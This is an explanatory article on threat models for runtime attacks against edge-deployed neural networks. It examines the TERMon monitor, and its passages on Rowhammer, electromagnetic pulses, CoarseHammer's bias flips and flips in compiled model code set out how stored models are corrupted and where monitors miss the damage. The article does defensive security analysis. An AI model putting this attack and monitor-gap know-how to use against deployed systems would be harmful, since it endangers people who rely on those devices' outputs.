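# Threat models for runtime attacks on edge AI: what is in scope and what a monitor must trust

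## The deployed model, its monitor and the parts of a threat model

Edge AI means running a trained neural network on the device that gathers the data, such as a camera, a vehicle or a factory sensor, instead of sending the data to a server. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reasons for doing this, which are privacy, power, latency and throughput. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient data elsewhere, and a self-driving car cannot wait for a reply from a data centre. But the network then runs on hardware that strangers can reach and that weather and wear can damage.

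A runtime attack targets such a network after training, while it is in use. The attacker may change the numbers that the device stores or the inputs that reach it. Hardware faults and changed surroundings can do similar damage without an attacker. A runtime monitor watches a deployed model during use and flags inferences or model states that it classifies as abnormal. An inference is one pass of one input through the network. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes one such monitor, a small hardware circuit that compares each inference with the model's normal behaviour. How far users can rely on a monitor's flags, or on the absence of flags, depends on its threat model, which states what the monitor protects, who may attack, what attackers want, know and can do, and what is out of scope.

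### One inference, from sensor to actuator

Take a camera that has to decide which of ten kinds of object is in front of it. The sensor writes an image, as a grid of numbers, into an input buffer in working memory. Program code then works through the network layer by layer. For each artificial neuron it fetches a set of stored numbers, the weights, multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias) and applies a simple function *f*:

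$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result *y* is an activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and they should stay the same afterwards, while the activations change with every image.

The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and most software treats them as probabilities. The code picks the class with the highest number and sends it to the device that acts on it, such as a brake, a gate or an alarm.

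The parts of a deployed model sit in different memories. On a microcontroller, a complete computer on one cheap chip, weights and biases normally live in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and activations live in the faster SRAM, as *MicroNets* (2020) describes. Both memories are small; *MCUNet* (2020) gives 320 kB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash for one popular chip. The software typically reserves a single block of SRAM, the "arena", for intermediate results, and *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) reports arenas of 205, 105 and 70 KB for three compact models. Phones and larger boards add a separate main memory, usually DRAM. How an attacker can change a weight therefore depends on the device.

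Nothing along this path tests whether the answer is right. Weights are data, and the program can multiply by a wrong weight as easily as by a correct one, so the error doesn't by itself cause a crash. Softmax then converts whatever scores it receives into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a damaged weight upstream makes every score ten times larger, the first class gets 0.99995 and the other two get almost zero, so the damage makes the model more confident. An unfamiliar or deliberately altered image can also produce a high score, even when every weight is intact.

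Sateesan and Dushku call this silent failure, meaning that the output is valid in form and often high in confidence even though the computation or the input can no longer be trusted. Hardware engineers use a related term, silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) defines it as hardware faults that bypass system-level detection. The paper is about training large language models, but the definition fits a camera equally well.

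### Bits and number formats

How far a damaged weight can stray depends on how the device writes it down. FP32, the standard format for training, uses 32 bits in a kind of binary scientific notation: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, write its value as

$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

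where *s* is the sign bit, *e* the exponent field and *m* the mantissa. FP8 packs the same idea into eight bits. The variant that matters for weights, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, give its largest value as 448.

INT8 has no exponent. It stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and many weights share a scale that converts the stored numbers back into real values. Breier and colleagues call it the prevalent format for inference at the edge, and saving memory is one clear reason. The network on which Sateesan and Dushku mainly test TERMon has about 0.6 million parameters, which need 2.4 MB at four bytes each, more than twice the flash of the chip above, but only 0.6 MB at one byte each, which fits.

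Now flip one bit. In a floating-point number, flipping exponent bit *p* (counting from zero) multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2<sup>*p*</sup>, a rule that *RangeGuard* (2026) states for ordinary values. For the top exponent bit of FP32 that factor is 2<sup>128</sup>. Here is what the worst single flip does to a weight of roughly 0.05, assuming an INT8 scale that spreads the 256 steps over about −1 to 1:

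| Format | Layout | Largest magnitude | 0.05 after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa bits | about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 1.7 × 10<sup>37</sup> |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 sign, 4 exponent, 3 mantissa bits | 448 | 13 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number with a shared scale | 128 steps | about −0.96 |

The INT8 weight is badly wrong, but its magnitude is still plausible for a weight. The FP32 value is so large that it dominates every sum it enters. Most FP32 flips change the value far less, because 23 of the 32 bits belong to the mantissa, and flipping the least significant one changes the value by only about one part in ten million. According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the worst error in general grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer and doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number.

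Floating-point formats also reserve some bit patterns for "not a number", or NaN, the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. E4M3 has one such pattern for each sign, which differs by one bit from the pattern for 448. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The program can still return a label, because checking whether one score is larger than another returns false when either is NaN, and the search for the largest score still finishes.

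### Two ways to watch a model

A monitor can check a model's weights or its behaviour. An integrity check tests whether the stored weights have changed, regardless of how the change affects the model. In a typical design, the device computes a short checksum or hash of the weights before deployment, then recomputes it during use and compares the two. A behavioural check tests whether the model's activity and outputs stay in their normal range, and does not distinguish between possible causes of a departure.

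A hash check and a behavioural check cannot replace each other. A hash can detect a flipped mantissa bit that alters no decision, but it cannot detect a doctored image or a dirty lens, because these leave the weights intact. A behavioural check can in principle detect all of these, but only if they change the quantities it measures. Sateesan and Dushku base the choice on how disruptive the response would be. If reloading the model causes little disruption, an alarm for every changed bit is fine. On a satellite, halting the system to repair a harmless flip may be more disruptive than leaving the flip in place.

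Normal behaviour varies, so a behavioural check will sometimes flag a healthy inference wherever its limit is set. Integrity checks largely avoid this problem. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inferences that the monitor flags. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes 864,000 inferences a day, so a false-positive rate of one per cent would produce 8,640 flags a day on a healthy model.

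A persistent anomaly has a cause that stays active over many inferences. For example, a corrupted weight remains in use until someone restores it or reloads the model, and a failing sensor keeps failing. A transient anomaly affects a single inference, as when the model receives one odd or doctored image. The monitor has only one chance to detect a transient anomaly but many chances to detect a persistent one, even though a persistent anomaly may not spoil every answer or raise a flag each time.

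### TERMon's eight features and its range check

TERMon is a behavioural check that uses only eight monitored features, which are numbers computed from an inference and passed to the monitor. It does not re-run the model, repair it or identify the cause of a problem.

| Where | Monitored feature |
|---|---|
| Input | Mean of the input values |
| Input | Standard deviation of the input values |
| First convolutional layer | Mean activation after ReLU |
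| First convolutional layer | Share of activations equal to zero |
| First fully connected layer | Largest activation after ReLU |
| Output | Highest class probability |
| Output | Gap between the highest and second-highest class |
| Output | Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes |

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. A fully connected layer combines all its inputs at once. The two input features detect changes in the data, such as a loss of contrast. The activation features detect changes in the computation, especially the very large values that corrupted weights tend to produce. The output features describe the model's confidence. All of these features take little computation and memory, because a running sum, a count of zeros or a running maximum needs only one pass over the values and no copy of the whole layer.

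The normal ranges come from clean inferences, which Sateesan and Dushku define as inferences by an uncorrupted model on inputs that resemble its training data and that nobody has altered. They ran their test network on 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and grouped the results by the class that the model predicted. For each class *c* and feature *j* they then set a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit *h*. An inference with predicted class *c* and features *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>8</sub> passes only if

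$$\ell_{c,j} \le x_j \le h_{c,j} \quad \text{for every } j = 1,\dots,8$$

and TERMon flags it if even one feature falls outside.

A false-positive budget of 1% sets the width of the ranges. The budget is split equally among eight features, so each gets 0.125%, half for values that are too low and half for values that are too high. The limits are therefore the 0.0625th and 99.9375th percentiles of each feature's values in clean inferences. The chance that at least one feature falls outside its range is at most the sum of the eight separate chances, so the overall false-positive rate stays within 1% on the data used to set the limits. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so only about three clean inferences lie beyond each limit, and a few unusual images can determine where it falls.

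TERMon compares each inference with clean inferences that had the same predicted class, such as "ship". Behaviour that is ordinary for the model as a whole may be unusual for one class, and a single range for all classes would miss the mismatch. TERMon also tests each of the eight features separately. If it added the deviations into one score, one extreme value would count for less among seven ordinary ones, and Sateesan and Dushku expect many faults to show up in just one or two features.

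The hardware performs the comparison as a pattern match. Ten classes with two limits each give 20 thresholds per feature, and the circuit records one bit per threshold to show whether the feature lies above it, so eight features give 160 bits. Each class has a stored pattern in which some bits must be 1, some must be 0 and the rest do not matter, hence "ternary" in the monitor's full name, Ternary Envelope Runtime Monitor. Because the thresholds are the range limits, the match gives the same decision as the numerical test. A second stage combines flags from successive inferences to detect persistent anomalies.

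A range describes behaviour, so a new picture passes if its features look normal. So does a wrong answer, under the same condition.

### What the edge gives an attacker

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers by access: remote use of the software, privileged control of it, commands that reach the hardware's counters and controls, and physical possession. They note that physical possession, the strongest, is common at the edge, where an untrusted person may own the device. Isakov and colleagues divide physical access into measuring a device from nearby, probing the wires on its circuit board and opening the chip. Opening the chip usually takes a specialised laboratory and often destroys the device.

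Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that an attacker with physical or privileged software access can also copy the complete model out of storage. Isakov and colleagues observe that having a copy makes it much easier to find inputs that fool the model. It would be risky to assume that the model weights in a mass-market camera are secret.

Scarce resources limit the defence. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on attacks against on-device models and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers, but none of the defence papers, concerned inputs altered to cause errors. The reviewers point to the limited room on such devices for checking inputs and detecting attacks. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, add that unreliable network links leave less of a central log and force the device to cope alone. A monitor that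 needs a server to produce its result is poorly suited to these conditions, which is part of the case for a small circuit like TERMon.

### Writing the threat model down

A usable threat model has five parts: the asset, the attacker's goal, their knowledge, their capability, and the exclusions. NIST, the US standards agency, provides a standard vocabulary for the middle three in a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

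The asset is whatever needs protecting. A cryptographic chip usually has one, its secret key, but Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, identify several on an AI chip: the training data, the network's design and parameters, and the correctness of its output. TERMon concerns only the last, so it would not detect a thief who copies the weights without changing them.

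*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three attacker goals: stopping the system from giving timely service (availability), making it give wrong results (integrity) and extracting information (privacy). It grades attackers' knowledge from black-box, where they know little or nothing about the system, through gray-box to white-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and the definition includes attackers who know the defences. Sateesan and Dushku use "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters but doesn't use knowledge about the monitor. A monitor-aware attacker, who also knows the monitor and takes it into account, is harder to defend against, so a reader who sees "white-box" in a threat model should check which definition it uses.

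The NIST scheme's list of attacker capabilities needs additions to cover edge devices. Vassilev and colleagues list six: control of the training data, of the model, of the inputs during use and of the source code, limits on control over training labels, and the ability to send queries. Altering an input during use fits this list, but flipping a bit in a camera's memory fits poorly, because their examples of model control are planting a hidden trigger and sending malicious updates during shared training. They leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity and omit flaws that no attacker exploits. Those choices suit a taxonomy of attacks on learning, but a monitor for edge devices has to deal with platform attacks and accidental faults too. Its threat model must therefore add the attacker's level of access and include unintended faults.

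An exclusion is an attack or fault that the threat model explicitly leaves out. Exclusions are legitimate because no defence covers everything, but every claim about the monitor holds only when no excluded attack or fault occurs.

A trusted component is a part of the system that attackers are assumed unable to alter, and the monitor's claims depend on that assumption. NIST's glossary entry *Hardware root of trust* describes an "inherently trusted" combination of hardware and firmware. "Inherently" fits because the trust is assumed from the start and nothing else in the system verifies it. The trust boundary separates trusted components from those an attacker may read or change. In TERMon, the code that computes the eight features must be on the trusted side.

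*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete threat model for a system that lets an outside party verify that a microcontroller ran the right model on a genuine input. One attacker wants to steal the model, and another wants to pass off a forged result. Both may control all ordinary software on the device. A hardware partition called TrustZone-M limits their control by splitting the chip into a Secure World and a Normal World, and the design assumes that the code in the Secure World has no vulnerabilities. That assumption is easier to believe for a small amount of code, so VECODI keeps the inference program out of the Secure World, and the paper reports a trusted part 95.64% smaller than in earlier designs. Most models would not fit in the Secure World anyway, because such chips have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory.

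VECODI excludes side-channel attacks (which read secrets from power use or timing), fault injection (deliberately causing hardware errors such as flipped bits in memory), invasive changes to the hardware and denial of service. The thief in this threat model may therefore hold the device and read out its flash memory, but may not disturb its circuits. The phrase "physical access" is too coarse for a threat model because it leaves open which physical acts count. Fault injection, which VECODI excludes, is central to TERMon's claims.

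## Specifying the attacker who corrupts stored weights

In TERMon's threat model, Sateesan and Dushku assume an attacker who can flip bits in the memory that holds the model's weights, either physically or with software that disturbs the memory. They add that ordinary hardware faults can do similar damage. They "abstract away the fault-delivery mechanism" and consider only what happens to the stored values. They do not state how many bits the attacker can flip, whether the attacker can choose which ones, or what the attacker has to know about the model. Research on bit flips since 2019 has found that each of these details can determine whether a model keeps its full accuracy or guesses at random.

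### Memory disturbance by a neighbouring program

A program can use an attack called Rowhammer to corrupt memory that it has no permission to write. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. When a program activates some rows often enough, nearby rows leak charge faster than the memory refreshes it, and a few of their bits flip. The attacker must run a program on the same machine and get the victim's data into a vulnerable part of memory. Even then, the attacker can flip only some bits, because only some cells in a given chip are weak enough.

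In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 of the kind that workstations and cloud providers use. Their attacker has ordinary user privileges and takes turns with the victim on the same card. They also assume that the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair a single flipped bit, is switched off. They searched four memory banks and found only eight bits that would flip.

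Lin and colleagues tested four of their eight bit flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights, a 16-bit floating-point format with five exponent bits. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one reduced average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 71% to about 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed almost nothing. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each of which damaged a different weight, but the attacker rarely needs all 50. With one of the harmful bits, eight attempts destroyed more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The FP32 attack failed on this card because none of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight.

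Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, and they expected ECC to stop the attack and to slow machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. ECC may no longer be enough. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that it was sufficient against four earlier attacks on graphics memory, which produced only tens of flips per bank, but the paper presents a stronger attack that exploits cards with ECC switched on. Corrupted weights may also be the smaller concern on such a machine, because *GPUBreach* (2026) describes memory flips that let an attacker take control of the host computer.

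Rowhammer belongs in the threat model of a phone, or of a vehicle computer that also runs other companies' software. A camera that runs only its maker's firmware has no neighbouring program to launch the attack, and a microcontroller with its weights in flash has no DRAM to disturb.

### Electromagnetic pulses

An attacker who can get close to the device can also use electromagnetic fault injection, in which a coil near the chip emits a short, strong pulse that induces currents in the circuits and flips bits. The attacker needs no account on the device and does not have to open the chip.

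To measure what one pulse does to a model, Breier and colleagues copied the weights of four image classifiers, in four number formats, onto a 4 MB SRAM chip one piece at a time. After each pulse, they read the piece back, put it into the model and ran the model on a separate graphics card that the pulse had not affected. This produced 352 damaged models. On average, a pulse corrupted roughly the same share of bits in every format, from 6.0% for FP32 to 7.5% for INT8.

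The floating-point models collapsed to near-random guessing almost without exception. The one survivor was an FP16 version of the VGG-11 network, which kept 63% accuracy when the pulse hit only its last piece. In FP32 about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged piece became NaN, and a single one can be enough to ruin the output. The integer models did better, though how much better depended on which layers the pulse hit:

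| INT8 model | Undamaged | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |

Integer models therefore resist electromagnetic faults only in some cases. Accuracy collapsed in every INT8 model in the table when the pulse hit its first layers. VGG-11 survived hits to its middle because most of its weights are in one layer of about 100 million parameters, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only 0.6% of them. Edge models have no layer that large. In INT8, TERMon's entire test network takes up 0.6 MB, so all of it, including the first layer, would fit on the 4 MB chip.

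### What an abstract bit flip leaves out

The advantage of ignoring the delivery mechanism is that a result about corrupted values holds whatever corrupted them, including an accident. But it holds only for the kinds of corruption tested, and the mechanism determines which kinds occur.

Sateesan and Dushku flipped between one and 500 of the about 19 million weight bits in TERMon's FP32 test network. A pulse that corrupts 6% of the bits would change more than a million. Sateesan and Dushku also picked bits uniformly at random, whereas the pulses overwrote whole stretches of memory with the same byte, and the same addresses failed again when Breier and colleagues repeated the pulse days later. Rowhammer flips a few bits in fixed places. Uniformly random flips therefore imitate scattered accidental faults better than they imitate either attack.

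The mechanism used to corrupt the weights also determines what else can fail. An electromagnetic pulse near a working microcontroller can make the processor skip an instruction, and Breier and colleagues cite an experiment in which one skipped instruction changed a prediction. TERMon's threat model excludes faults in activations, registers, arithmetic units and control flow. It therefore covers an electromagnetic attacker only when the pulse corrupts the weights and nothing else, and the attacker has no reason to limit the faults in this way. A Rowhammer attacker already runs code on the device, which is a concern for anyone who relies on other software there.

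Recovery also depends on how the weight was corrupted. Reloading the model removes the corrupted weight, but an attacker whose pulse damages the same addresses every time can corrupt them again. Accidental corruption is unlikely to recur in the same place unless the memory is failing.

A threat model can leave the attack mechanism abstract if it states the maximum number of bit flips, which memory regions they can affect, whether they are scattered or clustered, and whether the attacker chooses them. Readers can then check whether a given attack fits the model.

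### The same flip in two formats

A worked example shows where the enormous FP32 values come from. FP32 stores 0.5 with an exponent field of 126, because 2 to the power 126 − 127 is 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the leading zero adds 128 to the field:

$$2^{126-127} = 0.5 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 2^{254-127} = 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}$$

On an INT8 scale from about −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 is stored as roughly 64. Flipping the top bit, which is worth −128, changes 64 to −64, so the weight becomes about −0.5 and stays within the scale.

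Even the FP32 flip doesn't always do harm. If the input to that weight is zero, the product is still zero. If the weight was originally −0.5, the sum becomes hugely negative for positive inputs and ReLU replaces it with zero, so the network loses one neuron, which it can probably spare. With a positive weight, an input of 3 is enough to make the product overflow to infinity.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of such flips, puts the chance that flipping a parameter's top exponent bit causes serious damage at 42.1%. The study then considers four attackers. "Surgical" attackers can flip a particular bit, "blind" attackers cannot, and each may or may not know the model. For a blind attacker, who hits one of the 32 bits at random, the chance of serious damage per flip is at least

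$$\frac{42.1\%}{32} \approx 1.32\%$$

Knowing the weights does not improve these odds, because the attacker can't aim at the vulnerable weights. A surgical attacker who knows nothing about the weights can target the top exponent bit every time. In FP32, being able to choose which bit to flip therefore matters more than knowing the weights, and a threat model that specifies a "white-box" attacker but not how precisely the attacker can flip bits omits the more important capability.

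### The 2019 attack and its assumptions

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) targets INT8 models because they have no exponent bits. Floating-point models were too easy to attack because flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight could wreck a ResNet-18. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They then gave their attacker the weights and a small batch of sample inputs. The attacker could use these to calculate how much flipping each bit would increase the model's error, then flip the most damaging bit and repeat. Flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Other researchers later extended this kind of search to other goals, including planting backdoors.

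This attack was a landmark but is now mainly of historical interest. It ran in simulation and assumed that every chosen bit could flip. The experiment also encouraged the reassuring view that random damage barely hurts quantized models (those whose weights have been rounded to a format such as INT8), and that the only threat is an attacker who has a full copy of the weights and can flip exactly the bits they choose.

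Perfect aim is hard to achieve on real memory. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, estimate how hard. Suppose that the attacker searches *m* pages of memory for weak cells, that each cell is weak with probability *p*, and that the attack needs *r* exact bits in different pages. When weak cells are rare, the chance of getting all of them is roughly

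$$P \approx \left(\frac{mp}{r}\right)^r$$

With 1 GiB of memory (262,144 pages) and one weak cell in 100 million, the chance for a single exact bit is about 0.26%. For 28 exact bits, the average one earlier study reported for a small network, it is about 2 × 10<sup>−113</sup>. If attackers did need exact bits, a defender with good memory chips could reasonably have ignored the attack.

### The weak spot in quantized models

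Abumandour and colleagues present CoarseHammer, an attack that requires the model's architecture but not its parameter values or any data. Any bit flip in the right region is enough.

The region exists because "8-bit model" is a slight misnomer. The weights have eight bits, but some small groups of parameters keep a wider format for accuracy. In image classifiers these are the biases, which widely used inference software stores as 32-bit whole numbers. Each stored bias has a scale *s*, the product of the weight scale and the input scale, and flipping bit *k* changes the bias by

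$$\Delta b = \pm\, s \cdot 2^k$$

Suppose the weight scale is 1/128 and the input scale is 0.02, so *s* is about 0.00016. Flipping bit 30 then shifts the bias by about 168,000, in a layer whose normal values might be around 1. The software adds this bias to every output of its channel (the results of one filter across the image). It then clips the outputs to the 8-bit range, which leaves the whole channel stuck at its highest or lowest value for every image. The worked example's assurance that an INT8 weight stays within its scale therefore does not extend to the biases.

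Abumandour and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in an 8-bit ResNet-18. A random flip in one of the wide parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights did not lower it. In the six image and audio networks they tried, the 8-bit parts hold 90.3% to 99.8% of all parameter bits, so earlier tests with random flips mostly did not reveal the effect of flips in the wide parameters.

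When flips were confined to the wide parameters, each of the six networks fell to chance accuracy (the accuracy of always giving the most common answer) within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. Four large language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed 24 flips or fewer on every model. These figures assume that the attacker can make any flip they want in those parameters. In simulations with the very sound memory described above, CoarseHammer still succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks, including the 2019 one, never did. The attacker also doesn't need to track changes to the model. When the victim kept training the networks during the attack, four of the six still fell to chance in every run, although training repaired part of the damage in the other two.

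They also ran the attack on a desktop computer whose memory had the usual Rowhammer protection. In the median run, all four language models fell to chance accuracy, and most of the smaller networks fell to about chance. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attack requires the wide parameters to be in DRAM, so the experiment doesn't cover chips that keep them in internal memory. The biases on such a chip may be just as sensitive if something else flips their bits.

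The smallest network in the study, which recognises spoken commands with only 22,600 parameters, keeps 9.7% of its bits in the wide format. Up to 64 random bit flips anywhere in the model reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. So the rule that random flips don't hurt quantized models is least reliable for the tiny models that edge devices depend on.

CoarseHammer also poses a problem for existing defences. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most protect only the weights, and that one earlier scheme excluded biases as too small for Rowhammer to hit. Other defences protect the bits or layers that a 2019-style search would choose. An integrity check over all parameters would not have this gap, so a threat model should state whether "weights" includes biases and the other small groups.

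They also tested two behavioural defences. Ranger clips activations that exceed the largest values seen on clean data. It did not lower the attack's success rate on any of the six networks, because 8-bit inference already clips to nearly the same limits. DeepDyve runs a smaller model alongside the main one and repeats the inference when the two disagree. With 20 bit flips in each model, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but repeating the inference on a corrupted model produced another wrong answer. Its false-positive rate before the attack was 9%, far above TERMon's limit.

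### Flips in the program code

An attacker may corrupt a model's code instead of its parameters. Many devices run models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, with the steps of the calculation written out as machine code. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, searched this code for single bits that, if flipped, would reduce a classifier to guessing or badly distort an image generator's output. Across 16 compiled models, they found an average of 16,599 such bits per model, about 2% of the code they searched.

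The attacker in this study knows the model's structure but not its weights. This is enough because models with the same structure compile to the same code, and around half of the vulnerable bits in one program were also vulnerable in programs with the same structure but different training. On a server with ordinary DDR4 memory, Chen and colleagues attacked nine compiled classifiers five times each and needed 1.4 bit flips on average. Quantized models were hardly safer, at 1.4 to 1.6 flips, because their number format keeps weights from taking extreme values but does not protect the program's instructions.

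Bit flips can cause several kinds of damage. In one case, a flip changed which number a program compared with a limit, so every thread skipped its share of a layer's work. In another, a flip made the program write its results two bytes away from where it later read them, and the misread values were so large that they dominated the final answer.

A check on the weights can't detect any of this, since the weights are intact. Chen and colleagues compared their attack with five published defences for model weights and concluded that none would mitigate it. They reasoned from how the defences work rather than testing each one, but their argument is hard to fault for a defence that only compares stored weights with a reference. An integrity check needs to cover the code as well.

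A behavioural check like TERMon might do better here, because skipped work and enormous numbers should disturb some of its features, but nobody has tested this. TERMon's threat model excludes faults in control flow and feature extraction, so it doesn't cover code that skips a layer or computes the features wrongly. It needs to be clearer about whether it covers a code flip that corrupts only the data.

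### TERMon's results on corrupted weights

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 84.0% accuracy. They made three series of random flips in its FP32 weights and paused each series after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips to test the model on 8,000 images. This gives 18 corrupted models but only three independent series, because later models in a series contain the earlier flips. They did the same with FP8 weights. Each cell below gives the percentage points of accuracy lost, then the share of inferences that TERMon flagged.

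| Flips | FP32, series 1 | FP32, series 2 | FP32, series 3 | FP8, series 1 | FP8, series 2 | FP8, series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 0.9% | 0.0 / 0.9% | 0.0 / 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% | −0.1 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 0.9% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 72.7 / 100% | −0.1 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | −0.1 / 1.0% |
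| 100 | 49.6 / 66.5% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 73.8 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 73.3 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.1% | −0.1 / 1.0% | 0.2 / 1.0% | 73.8 / 100% |
| 500 | 61.8 / 81.4% | 73.3 / 100% | 73.7 / 100% | 73.8 / 100% | 73.8 / 100% | 73.8 / 100% |

In FP32, ten models lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences. The other eight lost at most 0.1 points, and TERMon flagged their inferences at about the same rate as a healthy model's, 1.03%. The number of flips predicted harm poorly, since ten flips ruined one model and 200 did little or no harm to another. *Terminal Brain Damage* estimated, from other networks, that a random flip has a 1.32% chance of causing serious damage. At that rate, ten random flips would cause serious damage about 12% of the time, 50 flips about half the time and 200 flips about 93% of the time, which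 is roughly consistent with these results.

Since a corrupted weight stays in place, TERMon does not have to flag every inference. It raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that, if flags on successive inferences are independent, even the harmful model with the lowest flag rate would trigger an alarm within twelve inferences with at least 99% probability. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes twelve inferences in 1.2 seconds.

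These results seem favourable for this kind of fault. Damage that ruined an FP32 model also pushed its features far out of range. A single set of ranges for all classes had the same average detection rate, 88.1%, as separate ranges for each class, so the corruption was not subtle.

The 88.1% is weaker evidence than it appears because the ten models it averages share much of their damage, so it reflects only a handful of damaging events in one network. Five of the models come from the second series, where most of the loss had already occurred after ten flips. Four come from the first series, and three of those have nearly identical results.

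Sateesan and Dushku also describe detection as proportional to the impact of the fault. The results are compatible with that, but every model lost either at most 0.2 points or at least 49.6, so the test has no intermediate cases, such as a corruption that lowers the score by five points or ruins only one of the ten classes. Such a corruption could be serious in a vehicle, and an attacker who can choose bits might aim for it.

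The FP8 results are even more limited, because all five harmful models contained NaN weights. TERMon flagged every inference from those models. The test supports the detection of NaN in FP8 but includes no case of harm from a large but finite weight. In one series, the model was useless after 100 flips, fine after 200 and useless again after 500. If the flips accumulated, one of the second 100 must have hit the NaN weight and turned it back into a number. With roughly 4.8 million weight bits, the chance that any of 100 flips would land in a particular weight is about one in 6,000, so the flips may not have accumulated as described.

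INT8 is a bigger gap because it is the prevalent format at the edge. Sateesan and Dushku tried INT8 and INT4 weights, but even 500 random flips had a negligible effect on accuracy. That left too few harmful models to assess detection, so they set both formats aside. This was sensible for a test with random flips, but Rakin and colleagues had ruined an 8-bit network with 13 chosen flips seven years earlier, and CoarseHammer needs neither the weights nor precise targeting. Harmful INT8 corruptions are therefore possible, but TERMon has not been tested on them.

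The FP32 detection rates may not carry over to INT8. One of TERMon's eight features is the largest activation in the first fully connected layer, which is well suited to detecting a weight of 10<sup>38</sup>. In an INT8 network that also stores its activations in eight bits, clipping caps this feature, and a stuck channel may produce values that clean images also reach. Ranger failed against CoarseHammer for this reason. Other features might still respond, such as the share of zeros in the first layer or the confidence of the output, and DeepDyve's high flag rate suggests that the damage is visible to a monitor that checks the network's outputs. It is not yet known how many of these inferences TERMon would flag at a 1% false-positive rate, but a fairly small experiment could settle this.

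The threat model and the test therefore describe different attackers. The threat model covers anyone who can flip bits in the weights, whether random or chosen, and cites the 2019 bit-flip attack as an example. The test makes at most 500 scattered flips in the floating-point weights of one small network, which represents a blind attacker or an accident. It is reasonable to extend the FP32 result to an attacker who targets top exponent bits, as in GPUHammer, because most of the harmful random flips were probably in those bits. Extending it to an attacker who selects bits for moderate damage, or to the biases of an INT8 model, would be guesswork, even if the attacker knows nothing about the monitor. Sateesan and Dushku list targeted bit flips and other weight formats as future work.

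## Specifying the attacker who crafts inputs

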